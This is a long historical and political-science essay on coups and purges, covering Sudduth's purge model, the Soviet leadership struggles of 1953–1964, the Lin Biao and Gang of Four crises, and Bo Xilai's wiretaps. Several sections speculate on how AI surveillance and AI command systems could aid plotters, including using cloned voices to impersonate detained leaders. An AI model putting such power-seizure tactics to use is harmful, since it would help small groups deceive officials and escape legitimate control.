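Communications less clearly favor the leader. In the model, people make independent mistakes about the regime's strength, so one officer's panic offsets another's confidence. If every commander in the capital looks at the same AI-generated map of who controls what, they may all make the same mistake. A false map could also persuade them more easily than a rebel broadcast, which officers know may be a bluff. But officers who stop trusting the map may go back to phoning their friends.

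If AI lets a keyholder plot with fewer accomplices, that might outweigh any improvement in detection. Suppose each recruit has a one-in-ten chance of giving the plot away, by reporting it or being careless. A plot with 12 recruits then has a 28% chance of staying secret, and a plot with three has a 73% chance. If AI monitoring doubles the risk from each recruit to one in five, those chances fall to 7% and 51%. Three people with access to a command system would therefore be more likely to keep their plot secret under AI monitoring than 12 colonels would be without it. These numbers are invented, and real recruits do not carry equal or independent risks. Baker and colleagues' model cannot represent this kind of plot because it assumes that no participant can affect the result alone.

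### Why leaders purge so often

A leader needs much less coordination to purge a general than generals need to remove a leader. He can send an order down an existing chain of command, and the victim's vacant post gives somebody else a reason to accept the purge. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) uses news reports to identify purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. It counts only purges of people with access to armed force, meaning officers and the civilians who head the security apparatus. The motive also had to be political, such as the victim's popularity, his criticism of policy or a suspected plot. Leaders carried out purges in 320 of the 3,200 leader-years.

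In her estimates, the odds that a coup would unseat the leader in a given year were about 90% lower in regimes with at least one political party than in regimes with none, after controlling for income, military spending and the leader's time in office. The odds of a purge were almost the same in both, though regimes with parties purged somewhat less in models that also included the estimated risk of a coup. Her measure covers any dictatorship with a party, not only those where one party controls the army.

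Sudduth uses a two-period model to argue that leaders purge when they are temporarily safe, rather than when they are most afraid, which is the common view. Suppose the generals have a 10% chance of pulling off a coup today but expect that chance to recover to 30% next year. The leader can dismiss enough of them to keep next year's chance at 10%. They will accept this because waiting leaves them no worse off than striking now. If their chance is already 30% and would stay there, any dismissal that weakens them gives them a reason to strike at once. Unlike Svolik's model, this one does not need secrecy, because the generals accept the dismissals even though they see exactly what the leader is doing.

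Leaders who have just taken power by coup have shown everyone that enough armed men support them, and Sudduth finds that they face a low risk of being overthrown in their first years. In the first year, their odds of purging are about three times those of leaders who came to office in other ways, even excluding purges of people who fought them during the coup. The gap shrinks as they stay in office and is no longer statistically significant after about five years.

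She also compares years within the same country. When estimated coup risk is one percentage point higher, the odds of a purge are about 10% lower in one model and 7% lower in another. One point is a large change, because the estimated risk for a typical leader is under 2.5% a year.

Some evidence points the other way, since leaders do sometimes dismiss dangerous men when the risk of a coup is high. In Pakistan in 1999, the prime minister dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army removed the prime minister within a day. Sudduth cites this case to show why a leader who fears a coup should hold back, but it also shows that some do not. In her data, the odds of a purge were about twice as high for leaders who had survived a failed coup. *The Morning After*, a study of more than 23,000 cabinet members, suggests that a failed coup leaves a dictator both insecure, because someone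 tried to remove him, and stronger, because they lost. A purge after a failed coup is therefore consistent with both sides of the argument, since either his insecurity or his strength could have prompted it.

Her measure of coup risk is another weakness. Nobody can observe the risk directly, so she estimates it from national income, military spending, the leader's tenure and similar facts, which may bear little relation to what a dictator hears from his secret police. She also had to drop North Korea, Mongolia, East Germany and Afghanistan for lack of information. All four have had communist governments, and a theory of purges in single-party regimes has to explain their secrecy.

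Xi reached the top post through the party's normal procedure. According to Sudduth, leaders who take power this way purge least at the start and more as they become established. Xi's purge of the high command since 2023 fits this pattern, but investigators had already opened a case against a retired vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission less than two years after Xi took office.

Purges also carry risks that do not appear in the coup data. Paine reports that regimes built around one ruler had armed conflict in 22% of years, compared with 14% for other authoritarian regimes. People whom a ruler shuts out of the capital may fight him from the provinces. That risk is probably smaller in China, where an expelled general has no region or ethnic group to lead.

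Sudduth's model would predict the heaviest purges soon after AI surveillance gives a leader an advantage over the elite that he does not expect to keep. If the generals expect to learn within a year or two how to evade the new system, they will accept dismissals in the meantime, so the leader has a reason to purge them before they learn. If surveillance weakens them permanently, they have no recovery to wait for and no reason to tolerate a further loss, so the leader gains nothing by provoking them. A system that searches everyone's bank records and messages will also give the leader many more officials to suspect. The model leaves out this simpler effect, which could be much larger.

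## The Soviet struggles of 1953 to 1964

Stalin died in March 1953 without a settled successor, and his colleagues fought over his place for years. In June 1953 they arrested the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria. In June 1957 most of the Presidium, as the party then called its Politburo, tried and failed to remove the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In October 1964 a new set of colleagues removed him. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian 2022) reconstructs the first two contests from party archives and memoirs and treats the third more briefly. Much of the evidence comes from participants who wrote years later and had reputations to protect.

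### Beria's arrest

After Stalin's death Georgy Malenkov became premier, which was then the most senior post. Beria took over the interior ministry, which included the secret police, its troops and the leaders' guards. He also ran the nuclear weapons programme. Khrushchev worked in the party's central office and looked like a minor contender.

Beria courted his colleagues, freeing the wife of the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from prison. He won public support by forbidding torture and reopening some of Stalin's worst cases. Torigian finds that the other leaders agreed with most of his policies, and that even their quarrel with him over East Germany was smaller than they later claimed. They feared what he knew more than his policies. He had arrested a former investigator who could incriminate Malenkov and Khrushchev, and his ministry was compiling its own reports on party officials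 in the republics. After his fall, the defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin, told the Central Committee that the Presidium had confiscated recordings of five leaders. Beria denied ordering any eavesdropping on them. Malenkov and Khrushchev had been afraid to talk at Malenkov's home, but they later agreed that nobody had been listening there.

The plotters' main difficulty was the guards. In Time's *Khrushchev*, which draws on his memoirs, Khrushchev recalls that the Presidium's bodyguards obeyed Beria, whose men in the next room could have arrested everyone at the meeting. The plotters therefore recruited General Kirill Moskalenko, who commanded Moscow's air defences, and ten other generals and marshals, including Georgy Zhukov, the most famous Soviet commander of the Second World War. Zhukov was easily persuaded because he believed that Beria had once tried to have him arrested. Malenkov later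 told Moskalenko that another marshal had already refused.

On 26 June the officers waited in a room near the Presidium meeting. According to Malenkov's assistant, Bulganin had smuggled them into the Kremlin in his car. Malenkov pressed a hidden button, and the officers came in and seized Beria.

Historians have found no transcript of the meeting, and the accounts conflict. Khrushchev wrote that Malenkov panicked and called the officers in before any vote, but told an adviser that he himself had proposed the arrest and everyone had raised their hands. Malenkov's draft speech proposed only to demote Beria to running the oil industry, and Anastas Mikoyan, another Presidium member, said he had agreed to nothing more. Zhukov thought some of those present suspected a military coup. Khrushchev made himself the hero of his version, and Malenkov's assistant did the same for Malenkov. When a Soviet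 newspaper finally described the arrest in 1988, it relied on Khrushchev's account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Paper Details 1953 Arrest of Beria*.

Beria's own men were guarding the Kremlin, so the officers kept him in a side room until about midnight, when thirty armed officers replaced the guards around the building. Then they drove him to a garrison and later moved him to an underground bunker. Zhukov had arranged an exercise outside Moscow to draw away the commander of the Moscow military district, a former secret police officer who supported Beria. Moskalenko took command of the district. Two tank divisions entered the capital, and troops surrounded the interior ministry's buildings.

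Beria's forces did not rescue him because he could not give them an order and the plotters kept the arrest quiet, as History Today's *Lavrenti Beria Executed* notes. By the time his subordinates could have learned of it, they would have had to fight the army in the middle of Moscow and defy the premier and the party leadership. Two of Beria's deputies, Sergei Kruglov and Ivan Serov, joined the winning side, and Kruglov took charge of the ministry. Torigian thinks that the police held back more from reluctance to fight the army than from respect for the party. The record doesn't show exactly how much each motive mattered.

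Party rules required a two-thirds vote to expel a Central Committee member and entitled the member to attend the discussion. Beria's colleagues denied him that right by keeping him in the bunker while the committee condemned him, which also kept him from accusing them in front of its members. Moskalenko then sat on the court that sentenced Beria to death that December. Because Malenkov remained premier, this was a purge rather than a palace coup, although the organizers had to plan it like a coup.

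### Khrushchev against the Presidium majority

By 1957 Khrushchev, the first secretary, was the dominant leader. He had pushed Malenkov out of the premiership and Molotov out of the foreign ministry. In May 1957 he criticized Molotov in front of writers and artists, many of whom were not even party members. Torigian argues that the other leaders moved against Khrushchev in self-defence, because he no longer consulted them and was humiliating them one by one.

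Khrushchev's opponents also worried about the secret police, which had become the KGB in 1954. Serov now headed it and reported mainly to Khrushchev. Bulganin, by then premier, complained bitterly that Serov was leaving him out. The opponents wanted to put the KGB under the whole Presidium, and apparently to give Serov's job to Bulganin.

When the Presidium met on 18 June, seven of its eleven full members wanted to remove Khrushchev as first secretary and have members take turns as chair. He would have lost if the Presidium's decision had been final.

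Zhukov, now defence minister, could speak at the meeting but did not have a full vote. He did not entirely support Khrushchev, and later admitted that he had suggested replacing the post of first secretary with a less powerful secretary for general issues, which would have kept Khrushchev in the leadership but limited his authority. But he would not let the majority remove Khrushchev, and he warned that the army would not support his removal.

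Serov writes in his memoirs that Khrushchev told him their opponents wanted to dismiss him too. Serov answered that he would not surrender the KGB without the full Central Committee's permission, and Zhukov said he would not give up the defence ministry either. Khrushchev objected that the Presidium had the right to decide. The two men who controlled the army and the secret police were thus readier than Khrushchev to ignore the Presidium's majority.

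Khrushchev's supporters now had to get the Central Committee to Moscow before the Presidium could announce his removal. Zhukov stalled by bringing up the role of Khrushchev's opponents in Stalin's killings, while military aircraft flew in committee members from around the country. Serov and Marshal Ivan Konev led about 15 to 20 of them, mostly soldiers or police officials, to the Presidium to demand a full session. Maksim Saburov, one of Khrushchev's opponents, admitted saying that officers had come that day and tanks would come the next. Serov also writes that Molotov telephoned Khrushchev to ask why tanks were moving at night. Zhukov blamed Moskalenko and called him an idiot.

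At the full session, Zhukov quoted documents showing that Molotov and another old associate of Stalin, Lazar Kaganovich, had authorized the execution of 38,679 people. Kaganovich asked Khrushchev whether he had not signed similar papers in Ukraine. A former secret police officer later claimed that Serov had supplied Zhukov's documents and destroyed the ones that incriminated Khrushchev. Serov said only that he had heard such papers no longer existed. The attempt to restrain Khrushchev failed. The committee condemned his opponents as an "anti-party group" and expelled its leaders, who had been the colleagues best able to restrain him.

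Zhukov became a full member of the Presidium as a reward, but he held the seat for only four months. In October Khrushchev and the other leaders turned against him while he was visiting Yugoslavia and Albania, and dismissed him when he returned. Torigian finds no serious policy quarrel behind this. Khrushchev had seen how much power Zhukov could exercise in a crisis, and one Presidium member cited Zhukov's compromise proposal from June against him. Zhukov did not fight back. In June he had been able to appeal from the Presidium to the Central Committee, but by October no party body supported him.

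### October 1964

Khrushchev treated his new colleagues no better than the old ones. At a meeting in August 1964, he told Dmitry Polyansky, a deputy premier, that he could not rely on him. He also promised to bring younger people into the Presidium after his holiday. Mikoyan believed this threat to the Presidium members' jobs provoked the plot against Khrushchev, and Torigian agrees.

Leonid Brezhnev, a senior party secretary, was at the centre of the plot against Khrushchev. He had help from Alexander Shelepin, a former KGB chief who now ran the party's control commission, and Vladimir Semichastny, Shelepin's protégé and successor at the KGB. The Ukrainian party leader, Petro Shelest, suggested simply meeting Khrushchev to discuss their complaints. Brezhnev nearly screamed at him that whoever spoke first would be the first to lose his post. When Brezhnev heard that Khrushchev might have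 discovered the plot, he wept and said that Khrushchev would shoot them all.

A warning of the plot reached Khrushchev. His son Sergei later wrote that he had heard about it from a former bodyguard of one of the plotters. Khrushchev asked Mikoyan to look into it, then left for his holiday on the Black Sea. On 12 October his colleagues called him back to Moscow by telephone. Semichastny recalled decades later that he had changed the guards at Khrushchev's homes and met him at the airport. He also claimed that Brezhnev had earlier raised the idea of killing Khrushchev. That claim is hard to trust without other evidence, because Brezhnev later dismissed Semichastny.

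The Presidium criticized Khrushchev over two days. When one speaker went on too long, Alexei Kosygin warned that Central Committee members might come and carry the whole Presidium out, as in 1957. On 14 October the plotters presented the Central Committee with a decision already made, and the committee accepted Khrushchev's departure without hearing from him.

Khrushchev probably had no good way to resist. Semichastny controlled the guards and the government telephone lines, and the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, did not defend him. Khrushchev had removed Zhukov himself, and Serov had left the KGB in 1958. He could not appeal to the Central Committee, because the plotters had already canvassed it. He may not have wanted to fight. People close to him recalled that he was 70 and tired, and that he was proud of having made it possible to dismiss a Soviet leader without killing him. Everyone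 involved, including the men who dismissed him, had reason to favour that account.

### Coercion or patronage?

In all three contests, what mattered was not only what each side controlled but which of those things it could use in time.

| | June 1953 | June 1957 | October 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | The army for the plotters, interior ministry troops for Beria | Zhukov, for Khrushchev | Malinovsky, who did not defend Khrushchev |
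| Guards and telephones | Beria, until the army replaced the guards | Serov, for Khrushchev | Semichastny, for the plotters |
| Files | Beria | Serov, for Khrushchev | Semichastny, for the plotters |
| The meeting | Malenkov and Khrushchev | The Presidium majority, then Khrushchev through the Central Committee | Brezhnev and his allies |

Beria controlled the guards, the telephones and the files at the start of the struggle, but he still lost. His opponents could choose when to meet him and could bring in soldiers he did not command.

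Torigian uses cases like these to challenge selectorate theory and similar accounts, which assume that a known group chooses the leader and the armed services enforce its choice. He argues that prestige, old grudges and compromising material matter more than policies or payments. Party rules are vague enough for rivals to fight over which body should decide, and the army and police can choose whose decision to obey. He thinks the rules still matter somewhat, because they discourage open violence and oblige the winners to make their victory look legal.

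*Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* relies heavily on transcripts and memoirs. The political scientist Victor Shih has argued that systematic data on elite networks would give a more nuanced picture of factions than these sources did, but his review calls the book a major contribution.

The rival explanation for the outcome in 1957 is party institutions and patronage. Charles Bohlen, until recently the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote that October that the outcome proved collective leadership was real. He saw no sign that anyone had used or threatened force. Some scholars describe a "circular flow of power", in which a leader appoints regional officials who then protect him in the Central Committee. Between March 1953 and February 1956, Khrushchev had replaced 45 of the 84 regional and republican party secretaries who answered directly to the centre. He had also given regional committees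 more say over budgets and appointments. Molotov later complained that Khrushchev had built his own Central Committee.

Torigian argues that many Central Committee members worked in Moscow, where Khrushchev's plan to move industrial management to the regions threatened their jobs. One of Khrushchev's allies acknowledged that Khrushchev's opponents had expected these members to support them. Serov recalled that some members waited to see who was winning before they signed the demand for a full session. Mikoyan, who backed Khrushchev, thought the committee would have approved his removal if the Presidium had presented it as already decided.

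Mikoyan's judgement is the strongest evidence against explaining the outcome by patronage alone, though it is one man's guess about a vote that never took place. The transcript of the full session cannot settle the question, because the committee met after Khrushchev had regained the advantage. Patronage helps explain why he wanted the committee to meet and his opponents did not. But his supporters there could help him only if they reached Moscow while he was still first secretary, and for that he needed Zhukov and Serov. Coercion probably decided whether the committee would have a real choice, and patronage made it more likely to choose Khrushchev.

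Zhukov's fall that October also suggests a limit to Torigian's argument. Zhukov was as famous as he had been in June and still had the same army. He could influence a dispute between two party bodies, but he would not fight a united leadership. His behaviour fits Perlmutter and LeoGrande's observation that communist officers take sides within the party but rarely act against it.

### What AI could have changed

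Automated monitoring would have threatened the 1953 plot most during its secret recruitment of officers. The plotters brought in eleven, and each one added to the risk of a leak. Software that compared gate records, travel and orders might also have flagged that several senior officers entered the Kremlin on the same day that the district commander was away and tank units were preparing to move.

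Even if AI monitoring had detected the plot against Beria, someone would have had to pass him the alert, and his deputies proved willing to work for his enemies. The problem was worse in 1964. The plotters canvassed many officials and depended on their silence, so monitoring could have exposed them, but the alerts would have gone to Semichastny, the KGB chairman, who was part of the plot. A leader who received alerts directly would be safer if he acted on them, but Khrushchev went on holiday despite a warning from a bodyguard.

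An AI command system could have changed what happened while Beria's troops stood idle. A system that treated his disappearance as an emergency could have alerted every unit long before midnight. But if it accepted orders from anyone with his credentials, the plotters could have ordered his troops to stay in barracks, and might not have needed the tanks. They would first have had to get those credentials from Beria or from a deputy with the same access.

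The 1957 contest depended on Zhukov's and Serov's refusal to give up their posts. If both men had commanded through AI systems, the result could have depended on who could cancel their access. A Presidium majority with that power could have cut them off after a vote, before their aircraft brought in the Central Committee. If only Khrushchev, as first secretary, had that power, he could have defied the majority without Zhukov's support. Engineers would have had to specify in the system who had the final say, even if the party's rules left it vague.

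Machines that could guard buildings, fly aircraft and confront troops without human crews would remove much more of the need for consent. With such machines, the plotters of 1953 could have replaced the Kremlin guards without finding thirty willing officers. They would still have had reason to seek the Central Committee's approval, as the winners did in all three contests. Its members ran ministries and provinces, and the new leaders needed them to keep doing so.

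## China from the Lin Biao crisis to the arrest of the Gang of Four

China's leaders faced two crises of this kind in the 1970s. In September 1971 Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao Zedong's chosen successor, died in a plane crash while fleeing the country. His friends ran most of the armed forces but never used them. In October 1976, four weeks after Mao's death, the premier, Hua Guofeng, arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies. To make the arrests, Hua's group relied on a bodyguard regiment, the broadcasting stations and the right to call a meeting.

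### The fall of an heir

Lin had been one of the communists' best commanders in the civil war. Mao picked him as his successor in 1966, and in April 1969 the party named Lin as Mao's successor in its constitution. Four generals close to Lin ran the general staff, the air force, the navy and military logistics.

The historians Teiwes and Sun, in *The Tragedy of Lin Biao*, describe Lin as a sick, reclusive man who had little interest in politics and tried to follow Mao's wishes as far as he could work them out. He advised a friend in trouble to be "passive, passive and again passive".

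In March 1970 Mao proposed abolishing the post of state chairman, the formal head of state. Lin and his allies kept suggesting that Mao take it. When the Central Committee met at Lushan that August, Lin gave a speech praising Mao's genius, and his supporters used the theme to attack Zhang Chunqiao, a radical close to Mao's wife, Jiang Qing. Two days later Mao called an enlarged meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee and stopped them. He then purged Chen Boda, a party theorist who had sided with Lin.

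The official account is that Lin wanted the state chairmanship for himself. Teiwes and Sun doubt that he wanted more power at all. They see a contest for Mao's favour between Lin's followers and Jiang's, mostly over trivial things. Lin ranked second in the country, but even his household had to guess what Mao intended. When Mao remarked at Lushan that an ancient king was no good but not as bad as people thought, Lin's wife, Ye Qun, asked scholars what this might imply.

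Mao did not dismiss Lin, but over the next year he made the generals write self-criticisms, replaced the leaders of the military region around Beijing, and added his own men to the group that ran the army's daily business. In the late summer of 1971 he toured the south by train and told regional commanders about Lin's errors. By then Lin had withdrawn to his villa at the seaside resort of Beidaihe. The China Project's *Lin Biao flew too close to the sun* describes him as "depressed, isolated, and vulnerable".

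According to the official account, Lin had been plotting since early that year. His son, Lin Liguo, was a 25-year-old air force officer with unusual authority over the service. He and a few other officers supposedly wrote an outline for a coup. They called it "Project 571" because the digits in Chinese sound like "armed uprising". The conspirators meant to kill Mao on his tour, but he cut the trip short and reached Beijing on 12 September.

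That night Lin, his wife and his son boarded a Trident jet at an airfield near Beidaihe. By most accounts, Lin's daughter had already told the villa's guards that her mother and brother meant to take her father away. The guards reported this to Beijing, and the premier, Zhou Enlai, began asking about the aircraft. The jet took off in a hurry and crashed in Mongolia early on 13 September, killing all nine people on board.

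### Did Lin plot?

People doubt the flight more than any other part of the official story, though it is also the best supported part. The Los Angeles Times' *Lin's Case Attracts Conspiracy Theories* describes the alternatives. One holds that Lin was never on board, based on Soviet press reports that none of the bodies was over 50. Another, from a pseudonymous 1983 book, claims that Mao invited him to a banquet and had him killed. Teiwes and Sun reject both. They consider the evidence that Lin died in the crash nearly conclusive, citing photographs of the remains and a journalist's interviews in the 1990s with the KGB experts who had examined the remains. The cause of the crash is less certain. The Chinese government blamed a lack of fuel, while Soviet examiners thought the pilot might have flown into the ground by mistake.

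The outline is weaker evidence than it looks, because a party historian in the military told Teiwes and Sun that the authorities compiled the text they issued in 1972 from the confessions of the son's collaborators. The outline's name came from a scrap of paper with the number 571 circled on it. The China Project treats the plan as authentic. The two positions are compatible if the young officers discussed a coup and investigators later wrote up their talk as a document.

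Little evidence connects Lin himself to any of this. The main exhibit is a short handwritten request to follow unspecified orders that his son and a colleague would pass on. Much of the rest is testimony from the trial of 1980–81, nine years later. One of Teiwes and Sun's sources said that Wu Faxian, the former air force commander, deeply regretted his testimony and said he had invented parts of it to please his interrogators. But a participant in the trial told Teiwes and Sun that officials had encouraged the defendants to speak freely, and the prosecution did drop some charges.

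Teiwes and Sun conclude that Lin "most likely (although not certainly)" knew of no coup or assassination plan. The historian Roderick MacFarquhar, recommending their work in Five Books' *Books by Frederick Teiwes & Warren Sun*, thinks it very unlikely that Lin plotted, because doing so would have gone against all his earlier behaviour. But Lin had never before been about to lose everything, so his earlier behaviour is a limited guide. Jin Qiu, in *The Culture of Power*, attributes the disaster to a mixture of government and family politics, with large roles for Lin's wife and son. Jin is Wu Faxian's daughter, which gave her rare access to the families involved but also a reason to prefer a kinder verdict.

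A handful of junior officers probably planned something in 1971. The four generals could have moved divisions, aircraft and ships, but they do not appear to have moved any for Lin, and Zhou arrested the generals eleven days after the crash. The episode should therefore not be described as a heavily armed faction's failed attempt to seize power.

An heir's loyalty is hard to prove, because a loyal heir and a patient plotter behave the same way until the plotter acts. Lin's years of obedience did not reassure Mao. If Lin was innocent, Mao's precautions against a plot helped to cause one by convincing Lin's son that the family was finished. But the precautions also worked. Mao spread them over a year and never gave the generals an order so threatening that fighting him was clearly safer than writing another self-criticism.

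### Four weeks in 1976

Torigian found that Hua Guofeng had watched closely how Mao and Zhou dealt with Lin's associates, whom they cut off from all contact during the investigation. Hua concluded that in such matters one should be extremely careful, proceed in steps and take the initiative, and he applied this lesson five years later against the Gang of Four.

Mao died ten minutes after midnight on 9 September 1976. According to *Hua Kuo-feng and the Arrest of the "Gang of Four"* (1978), Radio Peking announced it at four that afternoon, so the leaders had almost sixteen hours before the country knew.

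Three men mattered most in what followed. Hua, 55, was premier and first vice-chairman of the party, and Mao had chosen him only that year. Ye Jianying, 79, was a marshal and the defence minister. The generals respected him, although in February Mao had given the daily work of the CMC to someone else on the grounds that Ye was ill. Wang Dongxing, who had guarded Mao for decades, ran the party's General Office and controlled the regiment that protected the leaders.

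Their opponents were Jiang Qing, Zhang Chunqiao, the propagandist Yao Wenyuan and Wang Hongwen, a former Shanghai factory worker. All four had risen in the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against his own party's officials after 1966, and Mao had warned them not to form a "Gang of Four". Zhang and Wang Hongwen held two of the four seats on the Standing Committee, and Hua and Ye held the other two.

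Ye's first plan, in late September, was to wait a while after the funeral and then have an enlarged Politburo meeting criticize the Four. Zhang and others would go to lower posts outside Beijing, and Jiang would stay on as a figurehead. Wang Dongxing gave Hua written records of Mao's complaints about the Four to use against them.

In the Politburo, the Four could count on their own votes, while Hua had at least six. But if the Four lost, they could appeal to the Central Committee, many of whose members owed their seats to the Cultural Revolution. Ye and Chen Yun, a veteran leader, went through its membership list several times and concluded that they might lose a vote there. When another Politburo member, Wu De, argued for holding a meeting, the vice-premier Li Xiannian asked him whether he knew how Khrushchev had come to power. Wu recalled that the Central Committee had overruled the Presidium's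 majority in 1957.

Hua decided to arrest the Four. He and his allies recruited people one at a time or in small groups. Torigian writes that quite a few leaders sensed something was coming, but only a tiny group planned the operation. Some who wanted action against the Four would have left Jiang alone because she was Mao's widow, but Hua insisted on including her.

On the evening of 6 October Hua called a Standing Committee meeting in Zhongnanhai, the walled leadership compound in central Beijing. Participants later recalled that the stated business was a new volume of Mao's works. Such meetings were routine, so Zhang and Wang Hongwen came. Wang Dongxing's guards seized each of them on arrival while Hua and Ye waited in the hall. Yao came after a telephone call and was seized too, and other guards arrested Jiang at her residence. The arrests took less than an hour. Troops of the Beijing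 garrison stood by in case of serious resistance, but the guards met none.

Wang Hongwen said he had not expected his opponents to act so fast. Jiang wrote to Hua from detention to ask whether the Central Committee had decided on the arrests, but neither it nor the Politburo had done so.

The same night, Hua sent Geng Biao, a former general who ran the party's foreign liaison department, to take over the central radio and television stations with officers from the garrison. Geng's job was to keep the programmes normal, not to announce a victory as the plotters in Singh's account did. The government said nothing in public about the arrests for about two weeks.

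Late that evening the remaining Politburo members gathered at Ye's residence outside the city. Ye told them that the arrests carried out Mao's wishes. Wang Dongxing said that the Four had been preparing a coup, which left no choice but to act first. The members approved the arrests after the fact and made Hua chairman of both the party and the CMC. The full Central Committee did not give its approval until July 1977, nine months later. Ye admitted that the method had been exceptional and said the party would never use it again.

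### Shanghai's militia

The Four knew they could not control the army, so they had built up one armed force of their own, a workers' militia in Shanghai. Wang Hongwen discussed street fighting with his colleagues there and had them watch American films that showed it. After Mao's death the militia received more weapons, because Ma Tianshui, one of the city's leaders, feared a civil war.

Hua dealt with the militia by separating it from the people who could give it orders. He brought Ma to Beijing and on 7 October showed him the evidence against the Four. Ma called the arrests a palace coup and complained that Hua's group had made them first and looked for material afterwards, but he was now away from the militia in Shanghai. Strictly, the arrests were a purge rather than a coup, though they removed half of the Standing Committee without a vote.

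The leaders still in Shanghai put armed men on alert but did not know whom to fight. On 10 October *People's Daily* printed an editorial warning that splitters and conspirators would fail. Two of the city's leaders, Xu Jingxian and Wang Xiuzhen, took this as an attack on Hua, because they believed he and the Four were on the same side. When the whole city leadership saw the evidence on 13 October, one of them threw a document on the table and said anyone could have used it. Several asked why Mao had not purged the Four himself if he had been criticizing them since 1974. But the leaders gave in, and a team from Beijing under the navy's political commissar, Su Zhenhua, took over the city.

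### Why the radicals lost

Torigian finds little support for the party's long-standing description of the Four as fanatics who were about to seize power. The Four often courted the old officials whom the Cultural Revolution had ruined. Wang Hongwen sent Ye quails and went drinking with him, and Jiang told one rehabilitated general that she had protected him. They were also less radical in practice than in print. In 1975 Zhang asked his Shanghai colleagues what it would cost to replace wages in the city with direct supplies of goods. He dropped the idea when they told him it would cost several times the wage bill.

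The Four were not planning a coup either. Torigian agrees with several other historians about this, and thinks the Four expected to share power under Hua. In February 1976 Zhang told Ma to support Hua. *"Smashing the Gang of Four" Revisited* goes further, arguing from the memoirs of people who planned and carried out the arrests that it was Hua's group that usurped power.

Torigian attributes the Four's defeat to their personal histories. None of them had done much to win the revolution, and the party ranked people by what they had done before 1949. Jiang had been a film actress covered by the Shanghai tabloids, and for decades she faced a false story that she had betrayed the party in prison. Zhang claimed an earlier date of party membership than he was entitled to, and his wife had written propaganda for the Japanese after they captured and tortured her. Wang Hongwen had served in Korea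 and ended up playing the clarinet in a military band. Zhang once sent a thousand people to search the public security ministry's archives, and they took away more than fifty items about Jiang, but the generals still remembered that the Four had persecuted them.

Zhang's military career shows the problem best. He had grander titles than most generals, as head of the army's General Political Department and political commissar of both the Nanjing Military Region and the Shanghai garrison. When he was appointed to head the department, he asked his daughter, "If I were to go there to give a talk, who would listen?"

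Prestige does not explain everything, though. If the elite despised the Four as much as Torigian suggests, Hua should have been able to win a vote in the Central Committee, but he and Chen Yun feared that he could not. Surprise and the guards probably decided the outcome on the night of the arrests, and the Four's unpopularity explains why almost nobody tried to reverse it. Victor Shih's review notes that Torigian's book also does not explain why neither side made the public security ministry a main weapon in 1976, even though it had become a feared instrument during the Cultural Revolution and Hua had once been its minister.

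### Hua's assets in an AI-run system

Wang Dongxing's guards were useful because they already worked inside the compound and their presence raised no suspicion. Software that runs the gates, cameras and duty rosters of such a compound would have the same advantage. Its operators would know where the targets were and could lock them in. People would still have to make the arrests, but a few dozen men were enough in 1976, so automation would not have greatly reduced the number Hua needed.

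AI could add a good deal to a group's control of communications. Hua's weak point after 6 October was that four prominent people had suddenly gone quiet, and their friends in Shanghai were bound to notice. Today, a group that controlled the leaders' secure lines could reply in its prisoners' names with cloned voices and generated messages, perhaps for days. It could also send each province a different version of events. In this way it could deliberately cause the kind of confusion that arose largely by accident in October 1976, when Shanghai's leaders misread who was on which side.

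AI might change the importance of formal titles most of all. Hua's title let him summon his victims, but Zhang's title as head of the General Political Department gave him no control over troops, because soldiers decided for themselves whom to take seriously. An AI command system would probably check credentials and ignore reputation. If it had listed the head of the department as someone who could give orders to garrison units, Zhang would have commanded troops for the first time. Hua would then have needed to cancel Zhang's access before calling him to a meeting, and whoever did that for him would have been one more person who knew about the plan.

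Monitoring would have mattered more in 1971. Lin Liguo's circle was small and within the air force, and the only warning known to have reached Zhou before the flight came from a member of the Lin family. Software that tracked aircraft movements and officers' travel might have detected the group sooner. But as in 1964, the alerts might have gone to the plotters, because Lin Liguo had free access to the air force.

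The arrest of the Gang of Four is an imperfect guide to a present-day coup because Hua acted after Mao had died and while he himself held the highest office. The guards, the broadcasters and the Politburo could therefore tell themselves that they were obeying the rightful authority. Conspirators against a living general secretary would start without that claim, and they would first have to take the guards and the secure communication lines away from him.

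Hua's victory that night did not last, either. On 1 August 1977, at a celebration of the army's founding, a giant portrait of Deng Xiaoping appeared on the stage. Deng had returned to office only weeks earlier. The whole audience stood and applauded. The party centre issued a notice calling this a serious political incident, and staff officers mocked the notice. Wang Dongxing lost his posts in 1980 and Hua lost the chairmanship in 1981, both to Deng and his allies. Deng had commanded armies in the civil war, and the generals listened to him whatever his title was. Forces that obeyed only the chairman's credentials would have given Hua a way to resist.

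## The Chongqing crisis of 2012 and the fall of the security chief

Deng died in 1997, and no later Chinese leader had his standing with the generals. Senior officials now competed mainly for promotion at the party congresses. In the autumn of 2012 Hu Jintao was due to hand the party leadership to Xi Jinping, and most members of the Politburo Standing Committee were due to retire. Bo Xilai wanted one of their seats. He was a Politburo member, the son of a revolutionary leader and, since late 2007, the party secretary of Chongqing, a municipality of about 30 million people in the southwest.

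### The wiretaps

Bo's police chief was Wang Lijun, a decorated detective who had worked under him in the northeastern province of Liaoning. In the New York Times article *Ousted Chinese Leader Is Said to Have Spied on Other Top Officials*, Ansfield and Johnson (2012) describe how Bo and Wang used state money to build a bugging system that covered telephones and the internet. Its stated purposes were to fight crime and keep the city stable. They hired several experts, including Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's internet censorship system, who advised on a cloud-based information centre for the police.

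The police first used the system in a campaign against what Bo and Wang called crime rings. Li Jun, a property developer who later fled abroad, recalled that he and other businessmen wrote notes to one another, took the batteries out of their phones and stocked up on unregistered SIM cards. Li Zhuang, a Beijing lawyer, took similar precautions while defending a client in Chongqing. He then phoned the client's wife to arrange a visit to a hospital on the outskirts of Beijing, about 900 miles from Chongqing, and Chongqing police were waiting for him there.

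They also eavesdropped on politicians. In August 2011 Ma Wen, the minister of supervision, called Hu Jintao on a high-security line from the state guesthouse in Chongqing, and special devices detected a tap. Two journalists told Ansfield and Johnson that operatives were also caught that year intercepting a conversation between Hu's office and Liu Guanglei, the official whom Wang had replaced as police chief. A political analyst said that Bo had tried to tap almost every senior leader who visited, to find out what they thought of him.

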